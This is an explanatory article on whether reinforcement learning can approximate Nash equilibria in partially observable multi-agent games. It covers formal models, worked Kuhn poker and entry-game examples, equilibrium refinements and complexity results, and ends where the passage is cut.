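# Whether reinforcement learning can approximate Nash equilibria in partially observable games with many agents

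## What is a partially observable Markov game, and what is an approximate Nash equilibrium of one?

A partially observable Markov game (POMG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act over time in a shared world that none of them sees in full. Some researchers call it a partially observable stochastic game. Poker is the standard example, since no player sees the other hands. Other examples are robots that each see through their own camera, and traders who know their own orders but not their rivals'. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a set of behaviours, one per agent, such that no agent can do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. John Nash introduced the concept in 1950.

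Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards it collects, has produced strong players of video games such as StarCraft and Dota, where much of the map stays hidden. Winning does not show whether these programs are close to a Nash equilibrium. Determining that requires a precise description of the game and a way to measure how much any player could still gain by changing only their own strategy.

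### The model

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, give a definition for any number of agents with any mix of interests. Apart from small changes of notation, the game is a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, Z, {rᵢ}, μ, H):

- N is the set of agents, n of them.
- S is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and no agent sees it directly.
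- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) has one entry per agent.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ after joint action a in state s.
- Z(o | s) is the probability that state s produces the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ).
- rᵢ is the reward function of agent i.
- μ is the probability distribution of the initial state.
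- H is the horizon, the number of steps in one episode.

At each step, every agent receives its own entry of the joint observation, all agents act at once, and the state changes. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the H steps. Different agents' rewards may be opposed, identical or anything in between.

Definitions differ slightly in how they treat rewards. Liu and colleagues make the reward a function of the agent's own observation, so each agent always knows what it has earned. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019), the reward depends on the state and the joint action, and an agent need not learn it at the time. The paper's example is a thief who takes a wallet without looking inside. The examples below use this second convention.

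### Why a policy needs a memory

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action probabilities. In a POMG, it must take the agent's whole history as input, because a single observation can leave out something the agent once knew. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with a corridor of four cells in which an agent senses only whether there is a wall directly to its left or right. The two middle cells look the same, so the agent can't tell them apart from its current observation alone, but it can by counting its steps. A policy therefore has the form πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ), where τᵢ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ) lists agent i's own observations and actions up to step t.

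A lone agent could summarize this history as a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states. With other agents present, that belief is not enough, because their actions depend on their own histories, which the agent has not seen. The agent also needs beliefs about those histories, while the others are forming beliefs about its history. Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary is sufficient.

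Letting policies depend on the agent's history makes the set of policies very large. An agent that can encounter K different histories, with A actions at each, has A^K deterministic policies, and K grows exponentially with the horizon.

An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has observed and done. Perfect recall determines which kinds of randomness an agent can use. An agent using a mixed strategy randomly draws a complete deterministic plan before play begins and then sticks to it. An agent using a behavioural strategy, which is what "policy" means here, draws a fresh action at every history, as a neural network with random outputs does. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall each kind of strategy can reproduce the effects of the other. Without perfect recall, some mixed strategies have no behavioural equivalent. A network lacks perfect recall if its input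 is only the latest observation or a context window too short for the episode, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that choosing such a network changes the game one is solving, not just the method.

### Special cases, and the game tree

Many better-known models are POMGs with something switched off.

| | Every agent sees the state | The state is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Markov decision process (MDP) | Partially observable MDP (POMDP) |
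| Several agents, one shared reward | Multi-agent MDP | Decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) |
| Several agents, each with its own reward | Markov game | POMG |

In a Dec-POMDP, hidden information can make coordination difficult even though all the agents want the same thing. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and each must enter a door. Both score 10 if they enter the victim's door together, −10 if they enter the empty one together, and −20 if they split up. A planner who could see both signals and send the pair through one door would average 6. Two rescuers who each follow their own signal average −0.4, since they split up 32% of the time. They would do better to ignore their signals and always enter a door agreed in advance, which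 averages 0.

Game theorists more often represent games with hidden information as trees, called extensive-form games. Each node is a position, each branch is a move by a player or by chance, and an information set groups the nodes that the acting player cannot tell apart. A tree can also represent simultaneous moves by putting them in sequence and hiding the earlier moves from the later players. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in their paper on *OpenSpiel*, a software library of games and learning algorithms, give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which one player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down before the other chooses. The order makes no difference because the second player hasn't seen the first player's choice.

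Kovařík and colleagues prove that unrolling a POMG into all its possible courses of play always gives a tree that has perfect recall and is timeable, and that every finite tree with these two properties comes from some POMG. A tree is timeable if every node can be assigned a time so that later moves have later times and all nodes in one information set have the same time. The only trees this excludes are those in which players forget things or lose track of time, which doesn't happen in any game that people play against each other.

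However, the two forms can differ enormously in size. Converting a tree to a POMG at most squares the size, since the nodes can serve as states and the only growth comes from the padding needed to line up the clock. To convert a POMG to a tree, Liu and colleagues' construction uses up to (∏ᵢ |Oᵢ| |Aᵢ|)^H states, where the product runs over the agents, because the tree needs a separate node for every course of play. Exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. They give a model with two states, two actions and two observations for which any equivalent tree with perfect recall needs at least 4^(H−1) information sets, or about 275 billion at a horizon of 20. An algorithm that runs quickly relative to the size of the tree may therefore be impractically slow relative to the size of the POMG.

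### Best responses and equilibria

Write Vᵢ(π) for agent i's expected return when the agents follow the policies π = (π₁, …, πₙ), and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i. A best response to π₋ᵢ is a policy that earns agent i the most while the others stay put. Agent i's gain from switching to one is

δᵢ(π) = max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π).

The maximum is taken over all policies with full memory, including ones that a particular neural network cannot represent. At least one deterministic policy attains it.

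A Nash equilibrium is a profile of independent policies with δᵢ(π) = 0 for every agent. An ε-Nash equilibrium, the "approximate" equilibrium of the title question, is one with δᵢ(π) ≤ ε for every agent. Here ε is in units of reward, so whether 0.1 is small depends on the stakes. To get a single number for a whole profile, researchers add up the gains:

NashConv(π) = δ₁(π) + δ₂(π) + … + δₙ(π).

NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and a strategy profile whose NashConv is at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Because NashConv sums what each agent could gain by deviating alone, it doesn't show how those gains are distributed among many agents. A NashConv of 1 among a hundred agents could mean that each can gain 0.01, or that one can gain 1 and the rest nothing.

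In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the usual measure is exploitability:

exploitability(π) = NashConv(π) / 2 = [max over π′₁ of V₁(π′₁, π₂) + max over π′₂ of V₂(π₁, π′₂)] / 2.

The current returns V₁(π) and V₂(π) have dropped out because they sum to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the best worst-case return, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Equilibria are also interchangeable: player 1's policy from one and player 2's from another also form an equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for games like chess and games like poker, covers only two-player zero-sum games because the guarantee means less in other games. For example, in the rescuers' game, "both always go left" and "both always go right" are both equilibria, but a rescuer from one paired with a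 rescuer from the other scores −20 every time. "Both follow their signals" is also an equilibrium, at −0.4, because a rescuer who alone stops following does far worse.

Two weaker notions drop the requirement that the agents randomise independently. Let σ be a probability distribution over joint deterministic policies. A mediator draws π from σ and privately recommends πᵢ to each agent i. Then σ is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by a rule φᵢ that replaces each recommendation with some other policy:

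E[Vᵢ(φᵢ(πᵢ), π₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[Vᵢ(π)] for every agent i and every rule φᵢ.

It is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no agent can gain by committing to one fixed policy before hearing its recommendation:

E[Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[Vᵢ(π)] for every agent i and every policy π′ᵢ.

A coin toss that sends both rescuers left or both right is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because their choices depend on the same coin. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) can include recommendations that an agent would refuse after hearing them, as long as no policy the agent could commit to beforehand does better than following the recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

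A POMG always has a Nash equilibrium if its horizon and its sets of states, actions and observations are finite. Each agent then has finitely many histories, and so finitely many deterministic policies. The POMG can therefore be treated as a one-shot game in which each agent picks a policy from a finite list, which is how Liu and colleagues set up the equilibrium step of their algorithm. Nash's theorem says that every finite one-shot game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Kuhn's theorem converts those strategies into policies that randomise step by step. With an infinite horizon the lists are infinite and this argument fails, although there are existence proofs from 1964 for fully observed games with discounted rewards. The argument also gives no practical way of finding an equilibrium, and it does not rule out equilibria that rest on implausible threats, which refinements of Nash's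 concept are meant to exclude.

### Kuhn poker, worked in full

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough that a reader can check all of this by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks or bets. If both check, the higher card wins. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls.

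The game is a POMG with two agents. A state consists of the two cards and the betting so far. Six deals times four betting situations make 24 states in which someone has to act, and there is one more state for finished hands. The actions are to bet (or call) and to pass (or fold), and a player takes a dummy action when it is the other player's turn. Each player observes its own card and the betting. The initial distribution μ gives each deal probability 1/6, and every later transition is deterministic. The reward is the chips won or lost when the hand ends, and the horizon is 3. Each player has six possible histories at which it must choose, so it has 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies.

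*AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives the equilibria as a family with one free parameter, α, between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 opens by betting with probability α on the jack, never on the queen, and with probability 3α on the king. If it checks and then faces a bet, it folds the jack, calls with the queen with probability 1/3 + α, and always calls with the king. Player 2's strategy is the same in every equilibrium. Facing a bet, it folds the jack, calls with the queen with probability 1/3, and always calls with the king. After a check, it bets the jack with probability 1/3, checks the queen, and always bets the king. According to *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), there are no other equilibria. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) computed the NashConv at forty points along the family and found a maximum of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding.

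The fractions keep the opponent indifferent between actions. Suppose player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack, so the bet comes from the king with probability 3/4. Calling then earns ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1 on average, and folding also loses 1. Since both actions are equally good for player 2, player 2 can call exactly often enough to make player 1 indifferent about bluffing with the jack.

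In a naive pair of strategies, both players bet or call with the king and otherwise check or fold. The table shows player 1's winnings in each deal when both play this way, when one of them switches to a best response, and at the equilibrium with α = 0.

| Player 1's card, player 2's card | Both cautious | Player 1 best-responds | Player 2 best-responds | Equilibrium (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
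| Jack, queen | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Jack, king | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen, jack | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2/3 |
| Queen, king | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4/3 |
| King, jack | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4/3 |
| King, queen | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | +1/6 | −1/3 | −1/18 |

Against a cautious player 2, player 1 can improve only by bluffing with the jack. Player 2 folds the queen and calls with the king, so the bluff wins 1 chip or loses 2, for an average of −1/2, while checking always loses 1. Averaged over player 1's three possible cards, the gain is δ₁ = 1/6. A cautious player 1 who checks cannot hold the king and will fold to any bet, so player 2 does best to bet after every check. Player 2 then wins with the jack against the queen, which raises player 2's return from 0 to 1/3, so δ₂ = 1/3.

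NashConv is therefore 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and exploitability is 1/4 of a chip per hand. The smallest ε for which the cautious pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium is 1/3, which is large for a game whose value to player 1 is −1/18 at every equilibrium in the family.

*AlphaExploitem* includes the same cautious policy among its test opponents and reports that the most any opponent can win from it is 0.250 chips per hand, which matches the average of 1/6 and 1/3. It also reports that an equilibrium player gets −1/18 chips per hand against this policy when moving first and +1/18 when moving second, which averages to zero. A tournament against an equilibrium player would therefore not reveal that the policy can be exploited, so distance from equilibrium has to be measured with a best response.

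### Learning while others learn

The best responses above were worked out from the rules and the opponent's policy, but a reinforcement learning agent doesn't need to know either. It plays many episodes, records which actions led to which returns, and shifts its policy towards the actions that did better. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that preceded better-than-expected returns. Q-learning updates an estimate of the return that follows each action and favours the action with the highest estimate.

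If the other agents hold their policies fixed, this is ordinary single-agent learning. Garrido-Merchán spells it out for the fully observed case. The others' behaviour folds into the transition probabilities that agent i faces,

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of [∏ over j ≠ i of πⱼ(aⱼ | s)] · P(s′ | s, a),

and likewise into its expected rewards. The result is an MDP whose optimal policy is exactly a best response. If the others act on memories that agent i cannot see, those memories become part of the hidden state and the problem is a POMDP.

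When the other agents are learning too, the πⱼ in this formula change from one episode to the next, and Pᵢ changes with them, so the agent's problem is non-stationary. In Kuhn poker, let q be the probability that player 2 calls a bet with the queen. A bluff with the jack is worth (−1 − 3q)/2 to player 1, while checking and folding is worth −1. Against the cautious opponent q is 0, the bluff is worth −1/2, and player 1 learns to bluff. Player 2 then learns to call. Once q passes 1/3, bluffing is the worse choice, and at q = 1 it loses 2 chips every time, though the cards and rules are the same. Player 1's earlier estimates of the value of bluffing are now out of date. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards, so it does not cover a training run in which all the agents learn at once.

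## Which equilibria are sensible, and must an approximate one be sensible?

Even if a training run converges and a best-response calculation gives a NashConv of zero, the policies may include plans that no sensible player would carry out. NashConv compares average returns, and an agent's plan for a situation that never arises has no effect on an average. Game theorists have proposed many extra conditions, called refinements, to exclude equilibria that depend on such plans.

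### An empty threat

van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, illustrates the problem with a game similar to one that Reinhard Selten used in 1965. A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already holds. If it stays out, the entrant earns 1 and the incumbent 3. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war, which leaves both with 0, or share the market, which gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1.

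"Enter, and share" and "stay out, and fight any entry" are both Nash equilibria. In the second, the entrant would earn 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the incumbent earns 3 whatever it plans, as long as the entrant stays out. But the threat to fight is empty, because an incumbent that actually faced an entrant would earn 1 less by fighting than by sharing. Any plan to fight with probability 2/3 or more is enough to keep the entrant out, so there is a continuum of these equilibria.

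Backward induction removes them all. It starts from the last decision, where the incumbent prefers to share, and then works out the entrant's choice given that. Selten extended the idea to games in which players sometimes move simultaneously. A subgame is part of the game tree that starts at a single node, includes everything after it, and does not cut through any information set. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Garrido-Merchán equates this requirement with Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule in single-agent reinforcement learning that an optimal policy must remain optimal from every later state.

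### Hidden information leaves few subgames

With a small change to the entry game, subgame perfection no longer rules out any Nash equilibria. Suppose the entrant can build a small or a large plant, the payoffs are the same for both sizes, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the size. The incumbent's information set now has two nodes, and no subgame can start at one of them because it would leave out the other. The only subgame is the whole game, so "stay out, and fight" is subgame-perfect, even though fighting is still worse for the incumbent whichever plant is built.

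Kuhn poker has no smaller subgame either, since neither player sees the other's card before the hand ends. At one end of its family of equilibria (α = 1/3), player 1 always bets the king. We can change this equilibrium so that player 1 would fold the king, the best card in the deck, if it checked and then faced a bet. NashConv is still zero because player 1 never checks a king, and the new profile is trivially subgame-perfect. Lists of the game's equilibria usually omit such variants because they differ only at histories that play never reaches.

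Most POMGs with lasting private information are like this. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in a class of partially observable games with public joint actions. The conclusion is correct, but the proof takes two steps that public actions don't guarantee. It treats the start of each stage as the start of a subgame, and then infers that the agents act optimally at every information set. Both steps can fail in Kuhn poker, where all the bets are public, as the example of the player who folds the king shows.

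### Selten's horse and the trembling hand

Selten's own example of the difficulty has three players and takes its name, Selten's horse, from the shape of its tree. Player 1 either hands the move to player 3 or lets player 2 decide. Player 2 either ends the game or hands the move to player 3. Player 3 then goes left or right without knowing who handed over the move. A common version has these payoffs:

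| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 ends the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 hands over, player 3 goes left | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 1 hands over, player 3 goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 hands over, player 3 goes left | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Player 2 hands over, player 3 goes right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 hands the move to player 3, player 3 goes left, and player 2 would end the game if it ever got to move. Player 2's plan makes no sense, since it would earn 4 by handing the move to player 3 and only 1 by ending the game. If player 2 planned to hand over instead, player 1 would want to let it move. In another equilibrium, player 1 lets player 2 move, player 2 ends the game, and player 3 would go right if it got to move. The game has no subgame except itself, so both equilibria are subgame perfect.

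In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been "premature" and proposed a stricter test. The test uses perturbed games in which players' hands tremble, so that every action at every information set has at least some small probability. Any limit of Nash equilibria of these games as the trembles shrink to zero is an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, also called a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

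The first equilibrium of the horse fails because player 2's choice matters once player 1 might tremble. Whether the second passes depends on the trembles. Let μ be the probability, if player 3 has to move, that player 1 handed over the move. Player 3's expected payoff is 2μ from going left and 1 − μ from going right, so player 3 goes right only if μ is at most 1/3. Player 2 must therefore err at least about twice as often as player 1. Selten's definition requires only that some pattern of trembles supports an equilibrium, so this one passes. But if both players tremble equally often, the only equilibrium that passes is a variant in which player 3 goes right with probability 3/4.

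### Refinements with explicit beliefs

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the beliefs part of the equilibrium. Their solution is a pair (π, μ), where μ(x | τᵢ) is the probability that agent i attaches to node x after its own history τᵢ. In a POMG, a node fixes the hidden state and the other agents' histories too. The policies must be sequentially rational, meaning that for every agent i, every history τᵢ and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

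Σₓ μ(x | τᵢ) Vᵢ(π | x) ≥ Σₓ μ(x | τᵢ) Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ | x),

where Vᵢ(π | x) is agent i's expected return from x onwards. The beliefs must also be consistent. There must be a sequence of policies that give every action positive probability and converge to π, such that the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from them converge to μ. A pair that meets both conditions is a sequential equilibrium. It rules out folding the king, because no belief about the opponent's card makes that fold a good idea.

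Perfect Bayesian equilibrium keeps sequential rationality and relaxes consistency. Authors differ on how far to relax it, and Milchtaich calls the notion "somewhat nebulous". The weakest version applies Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches with positive probability, and leaves all other beliefs free. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) uses a stricter version by Giacomo Bonanno. It requires a ranking of all nodes by plausibility, in which an action preserves plausibility exactly when it has positive probability. Beliefs must give positive probability only to the most plausible nodes in each information set. A program can check this condition more easily than it can check whether a suitable sequence of trembles exists.

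Markov perfect equilibrium, which economists usually credit to Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's work of 2001, belongs to games in which everyone sees the state. Each policy depends only on the current state s, and, as Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, define it, no agent can gain by deviating from any state:

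Vᵢ(π | s) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ | s) for every agent i, every state s and every policy π′ᵢ.

This concept excludes many of the punishment schemes that pricing algorithms have learned in simulated markets, because policies can't respond to past conduct unless the state records it. The agents in a POMG don't observe a common state, so the concept would have to be modified to apply there.

The implications run in one direction:

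extensive-form perfect ⇒ sequential ⇒ perfect Bayesian (Bonanno's version) ⇒ subgame-perfect ⇒ Nash.

The weakest version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not even imply subgame perfection. In fully observed games, every Markov perfect equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Van Damme notes that extensive-form perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one extensive-form perfect equilibrium, so a POMG with a finite horizon and finite sets always has a sensible equilibrium. This does not settle whether an approximate equilibrium will be near it.

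### What a small ε leaves open

Suppose play reaches some history of agent i with probability ρ, and that agent i, once there, could gain g by behaving differently from then on. Changing its policy in this way raises its average return by ρg. An ε-Nash equilibrium therefore guarantees only that

g ≤ ε / ρ.

If ρ is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the local mistake can reduce the reward by up to 10 units. No decision in Kuhn poker can change the result by more than 4 chips, so this bound rules out no mistakes there.

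Suppose that in the entry game the entrant enters by accident with probability 0.001 and the incumbent always fights. The entrant earns 0.999 on average and could earn 1 by always staying out. The incumbent earns 2.997 on average and could earn 2.998 by sharing. Each can gain 0.001, so NashConv is only 0.002, even though after every entry the incumbent earns 0 when it could have earned 1.

Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, detect this by dividing the regret at an information set by the probability that the opponent's play leads there. In the example, the division turns 0.001 into 1. An approximate equilibrium is sensible if this local regret is small at every information set, which is a much stronger requirement than a small NashConv.

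How much the difference matters depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game even if its unused plans are foolish, though those plans may keep it from profiting from an opponent's mistakes. They can do more damage when a program re-solves positions during play. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that a refinement of the local solution could cut the exploitability of the overall strategy by more than half. In other games, the unused plans can determine each player's payoff. For example, the incumbent earns 3 under the empty threat and 1 in the sensible equilibrium.

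### Exploration as trembling

Sampled training has trouble with situations that rarely occur. In a million episodes, a history with probability 0.001 comes up about a thousand times, but one that requires three separate deviations, each with a 1% chance, comes up about once. Policy-gradient updates also scale with how often a situation occurs, so learning in that situation slows as the other agents learn to avoid it.

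This can preserve an empty threat. Let e be the probability that the entrant enters and p the probability that the incumbent fights. Suppose each firm changes the log-odds of its choice at a rate equal to the expected gain per episode, an idealised form of policy-gradient learning. The log-odds of entering then change at rate 2 − 3p, and those of fighting at rate −e. It follows that p²(1 − p)/(1 − e) stays constant. From e = 0.5 and p = 0.90, entry falls to about 9% and then recovers, and the firms end at "enter, and share". From e = 0.5 and p = 0.95, entry dies out while the incumbent would still fight 88% of entries, and with no more entries to learn from, the incumbent never fully learns to stop fighting.

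Forced exploration changes the outcome. If the entrant must enter at least 1% of the time, the incumbent keeps getting evidence against fighting, p eventually drops below 2/3, and the threat no longer deters entry. Many reinforcement learning programs explore this way, taking a random action with a small fixed probability, so a population of such agents is in effect playing Selten's perturbed game. Exploration protects against bad plans only while it continues, and a schedule that ends it too early leaves the remaining ones in place. The kind of exploration also matters. Giving every player equal random noise imposes one particular pattern of trembles, which in the horse changed what player 3 should do.

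Another common device is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping one's actions random. Write Q(h, a) for the expected return of action a at history h, including any later bonuses, and T for the weight of the bonus, called the temperature. The best policy is then

π(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(h, b)/T).

Players choose every action with some positive probability, but they make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. If the action values Q include only the game's own payoffs, a profile in which all players choose this way against one another is a logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Garrido-Merchán matches it to the soft Bellman equation of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

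In the entry game, where each firm moves at most once, the two calculations agree. At T = 0.5 the incumbent fights 12% of the time and the entrant enters 96% of the time. At T = 0.1 the incumbent fights about once in 22,000 entries. The empty threat disappears at every temperature. But NashConv is about 0.17 at T = 0.5, compared with 0.002 for the profile in which the incumbent always fights, so someone choosing between the two by NashConv alone would pick the empty threat.

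### Algorithms that aim for perfection

Some researchers have built trembles into equilibrium-finding algorithms. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) reviews the earlier attempts. In 2017, Gabriele Farina and Nicola Gatti showed how to find an extensive-form perfect equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game by solving a linear program with a sufficiently small tremble, but the tremble generally has to be too small for standard solvers to handle. In 2018, they and Tuomas Sandholm replaced that program with a polynomial number of ordinary ones, but their method did not exploit the tree structure that lets other algorithms scale to large games.

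Bernasconi and colleagues gave the first iterative algorithm proven to converge to an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. It adds minimum action probabilities ε (trembles) and an entropy-like term of weight 1/λ, and shrinks both towards zero. They prove that in some games, removing the trembles first and the entropy term afterwards leads to an equilibrium that is not perfect. Their algorithm therefore keeps 1/λ below ε^d for a sufficiently large d. A situation reached only after several trembles contributes very little to the average payoff, but the entropy term does not shrink when the opponent rarely goes there, so it outweighs the payoffs unless its weight is tiny.

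Their algorithm reduced average local regret by orders of magnitude compared with standard equilibrium-finding methods on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker (a larger simplified poker game), and the bidding card game Goofspiel. Measured by ordinary distance from Nash equilibrium, it beat the standard methods on Kuhn, roughly tied with one of them on Leduc, and did worse on Goofspiel. They have no bound on how quickly the algorithm approaches a perfect equilibrium.

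Ren and colleagues tested different tremble sizes on seven versions of such games, with 12 to 34,952 information sets. Fixed trembles of 0.1 reduced local regret quickly but left exploitability high. Trembles of 0.001 were slower and did not reduce local regret in three-card Goofspiel. Their adaptive method, which starts with large trembles and shrinks them whenever the worst local regret falls below a threshold, gave good results on both measures.

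All of the work above concerns two-player zero-sum games, and the algorithms sweep the whole game tree instead of sampling it. Konicki and colleagues' algorithm for perfect Bayesian equilibrium has a convergence proof only for zero-sum games, but they also ran it on about 2,000 two-player games with mixed interests. After 5,000 iterations, the worst local regret averaged less than 0.01, in games with payoffs of around 10. They then used the algorithm in a training loop that repeatedly solves a small model of a larger game, uses deep reinforcement learning to find best responses to the solution, and adds them to the model as new strategies. In a Goofspiel-like game, using the refined solution mostly led to better models than using an unrefined Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game, neither was clearly better, possibly because most of the information sets in the models had only one node, so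 beliefs mattered little.

### The case against refinements

Refinements disagree even in tiny games. In an example from van Damme, player 1 can either make the final move itself or leave it to player 2, and earns 1 if that move is right and 0 otherwise. Extensive-form perfection allows player 1 to leave the move to player 2, because player 1 might be more likely to "tremble", or choose the wrong move by mistake. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme proposed in 1984, has players guard against others' mistakes but not their own, so player 1 must make the move itself. Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in a similar way. On-policy methods account for an agent's own future exploration when they value an action, while Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose its best action from then on.

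The justification for consistent beliefs is also disputed. Kreps and Wilson argued that a surprised player forms a new hypothesis about how everyone has been playing and derives its beliefs from that. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed that consistent beliefs cannot always be derived this way. Van Damme replies that the problem is the idea of reassessing the game, not the equilibrium concept.

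A more practical objection is that refinements require players to keep expecting rational behaviour from someone who has just behaved irrationally. In Selten's chain-store paradox, one incumbent faces a series of entrants in different towns. Backward induction implies that it should share every market, but most people expect it to fight early entrants to scare off the rest. Later models make fighting rational by adding a tiny probability that the incumbent likes price wars. Rosenthal argued in 1981 that players should instead assign subjective probabilities to every later choice. That seems a better description of what a trained agent does, since its estimates come from opponents it has met. Selten also treats trembles as independent of one another, which is unlikely to be true of a neural network's mistakes. An opponent that has blundered once is probably in a situation it rarely saw in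 training, so it may well blunder again.

Learning from experience may support a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium, called self-confirming equilibrium. Players in a self-confirming equilibrium are right about what happens along the path of play but may hold wrong, and even conflicting, beliefs about what would happen elsewhere. Nothing they observe contradicts these beliefs, so without exploration they have no reason to change them.

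Even a refinement that everyone accepted would leave several equilibria in many games, and it might eliminate the best one. In Selten's horse, the equilibrium that trembles eliminate gives all three players a higher payoff than the one that survives. In the rescuers' game, "always left", "always right" and "follow your signal" all pass every test in this section, because every signal occurs with positive probability and any deviation makes a rescuer strictly worse off. Yet following the signals gives an average payoff of −0.4, although the rescuers could have got 0.

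## Why is an exact equilibrium out of computational reach?

Every finite POMG has at least one sensible equilibrium, but the existence proof gives no practical way to find one. Hidden information makes policies so large that even a lone agent cannot, in general, plan optimally in a reasonable time. Separately, equilibria are hard to compute even in one-shot games with nothing hidden, because each agent's best policy depends on everyone else's.

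### The cost of hidden information

An agent with two possible observations, two actions and ten steps can encounter 2 + 4 + … + 2^10 = 2,046 observation histories, so it has 2^2046 deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits. The agent's own past actions don't add to the count, because a deterministic policy already fixes them. An eleventh step would raise the exponent to 4,094.

Having many policies does not by itself make planning hard. A fully observed MDP with 2,046 states and two actions has 2^2,046 deterministic policies that depend only on the state, but a laptop can solve it in seconds because dynamic programming works on one state at a time. Hidden information makes it harder to split the problem this way. The classical hardness results concern yes-or-no questions about a game whose rules the planner knows in full and whose horizon is no longer than its description.

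| Who is playing | The question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent (POMDP) | Does some policy have an expected return of at least K? | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with a shared reward (Dec-POMDP) | Does some joint policy have an expected return of at least K? | NEXP-complete |
| Two competing teams | Does one team have a joint policy with a positive expected return, whatever the other team does? | NEXP^NP-complete |

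Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the one-agent result in 1987, Daniel Bernstein and co-authors proved the one for cooperating agents in 2002, and Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved the one for competing teams in 2007. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. In NEXP^NP, the checker can also call a subroutine that solves NP problems.

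A planner for a single agent can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and discard each branch after computing its value, so it needs little memory. This no longer works with two agents, because what one agent should do after a signal depends on what the other would do after every signal it might have received. The obvious general method is to write down a complete joint policy, which is exponentially long, and evaluate it. With competing teams, the planner must also search through the other team's replies.

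Even getting within a fixed distance of the best return is intractable in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed this for one agent in 2001, and Rabinovich and colleagues showed it for teams in 2003.

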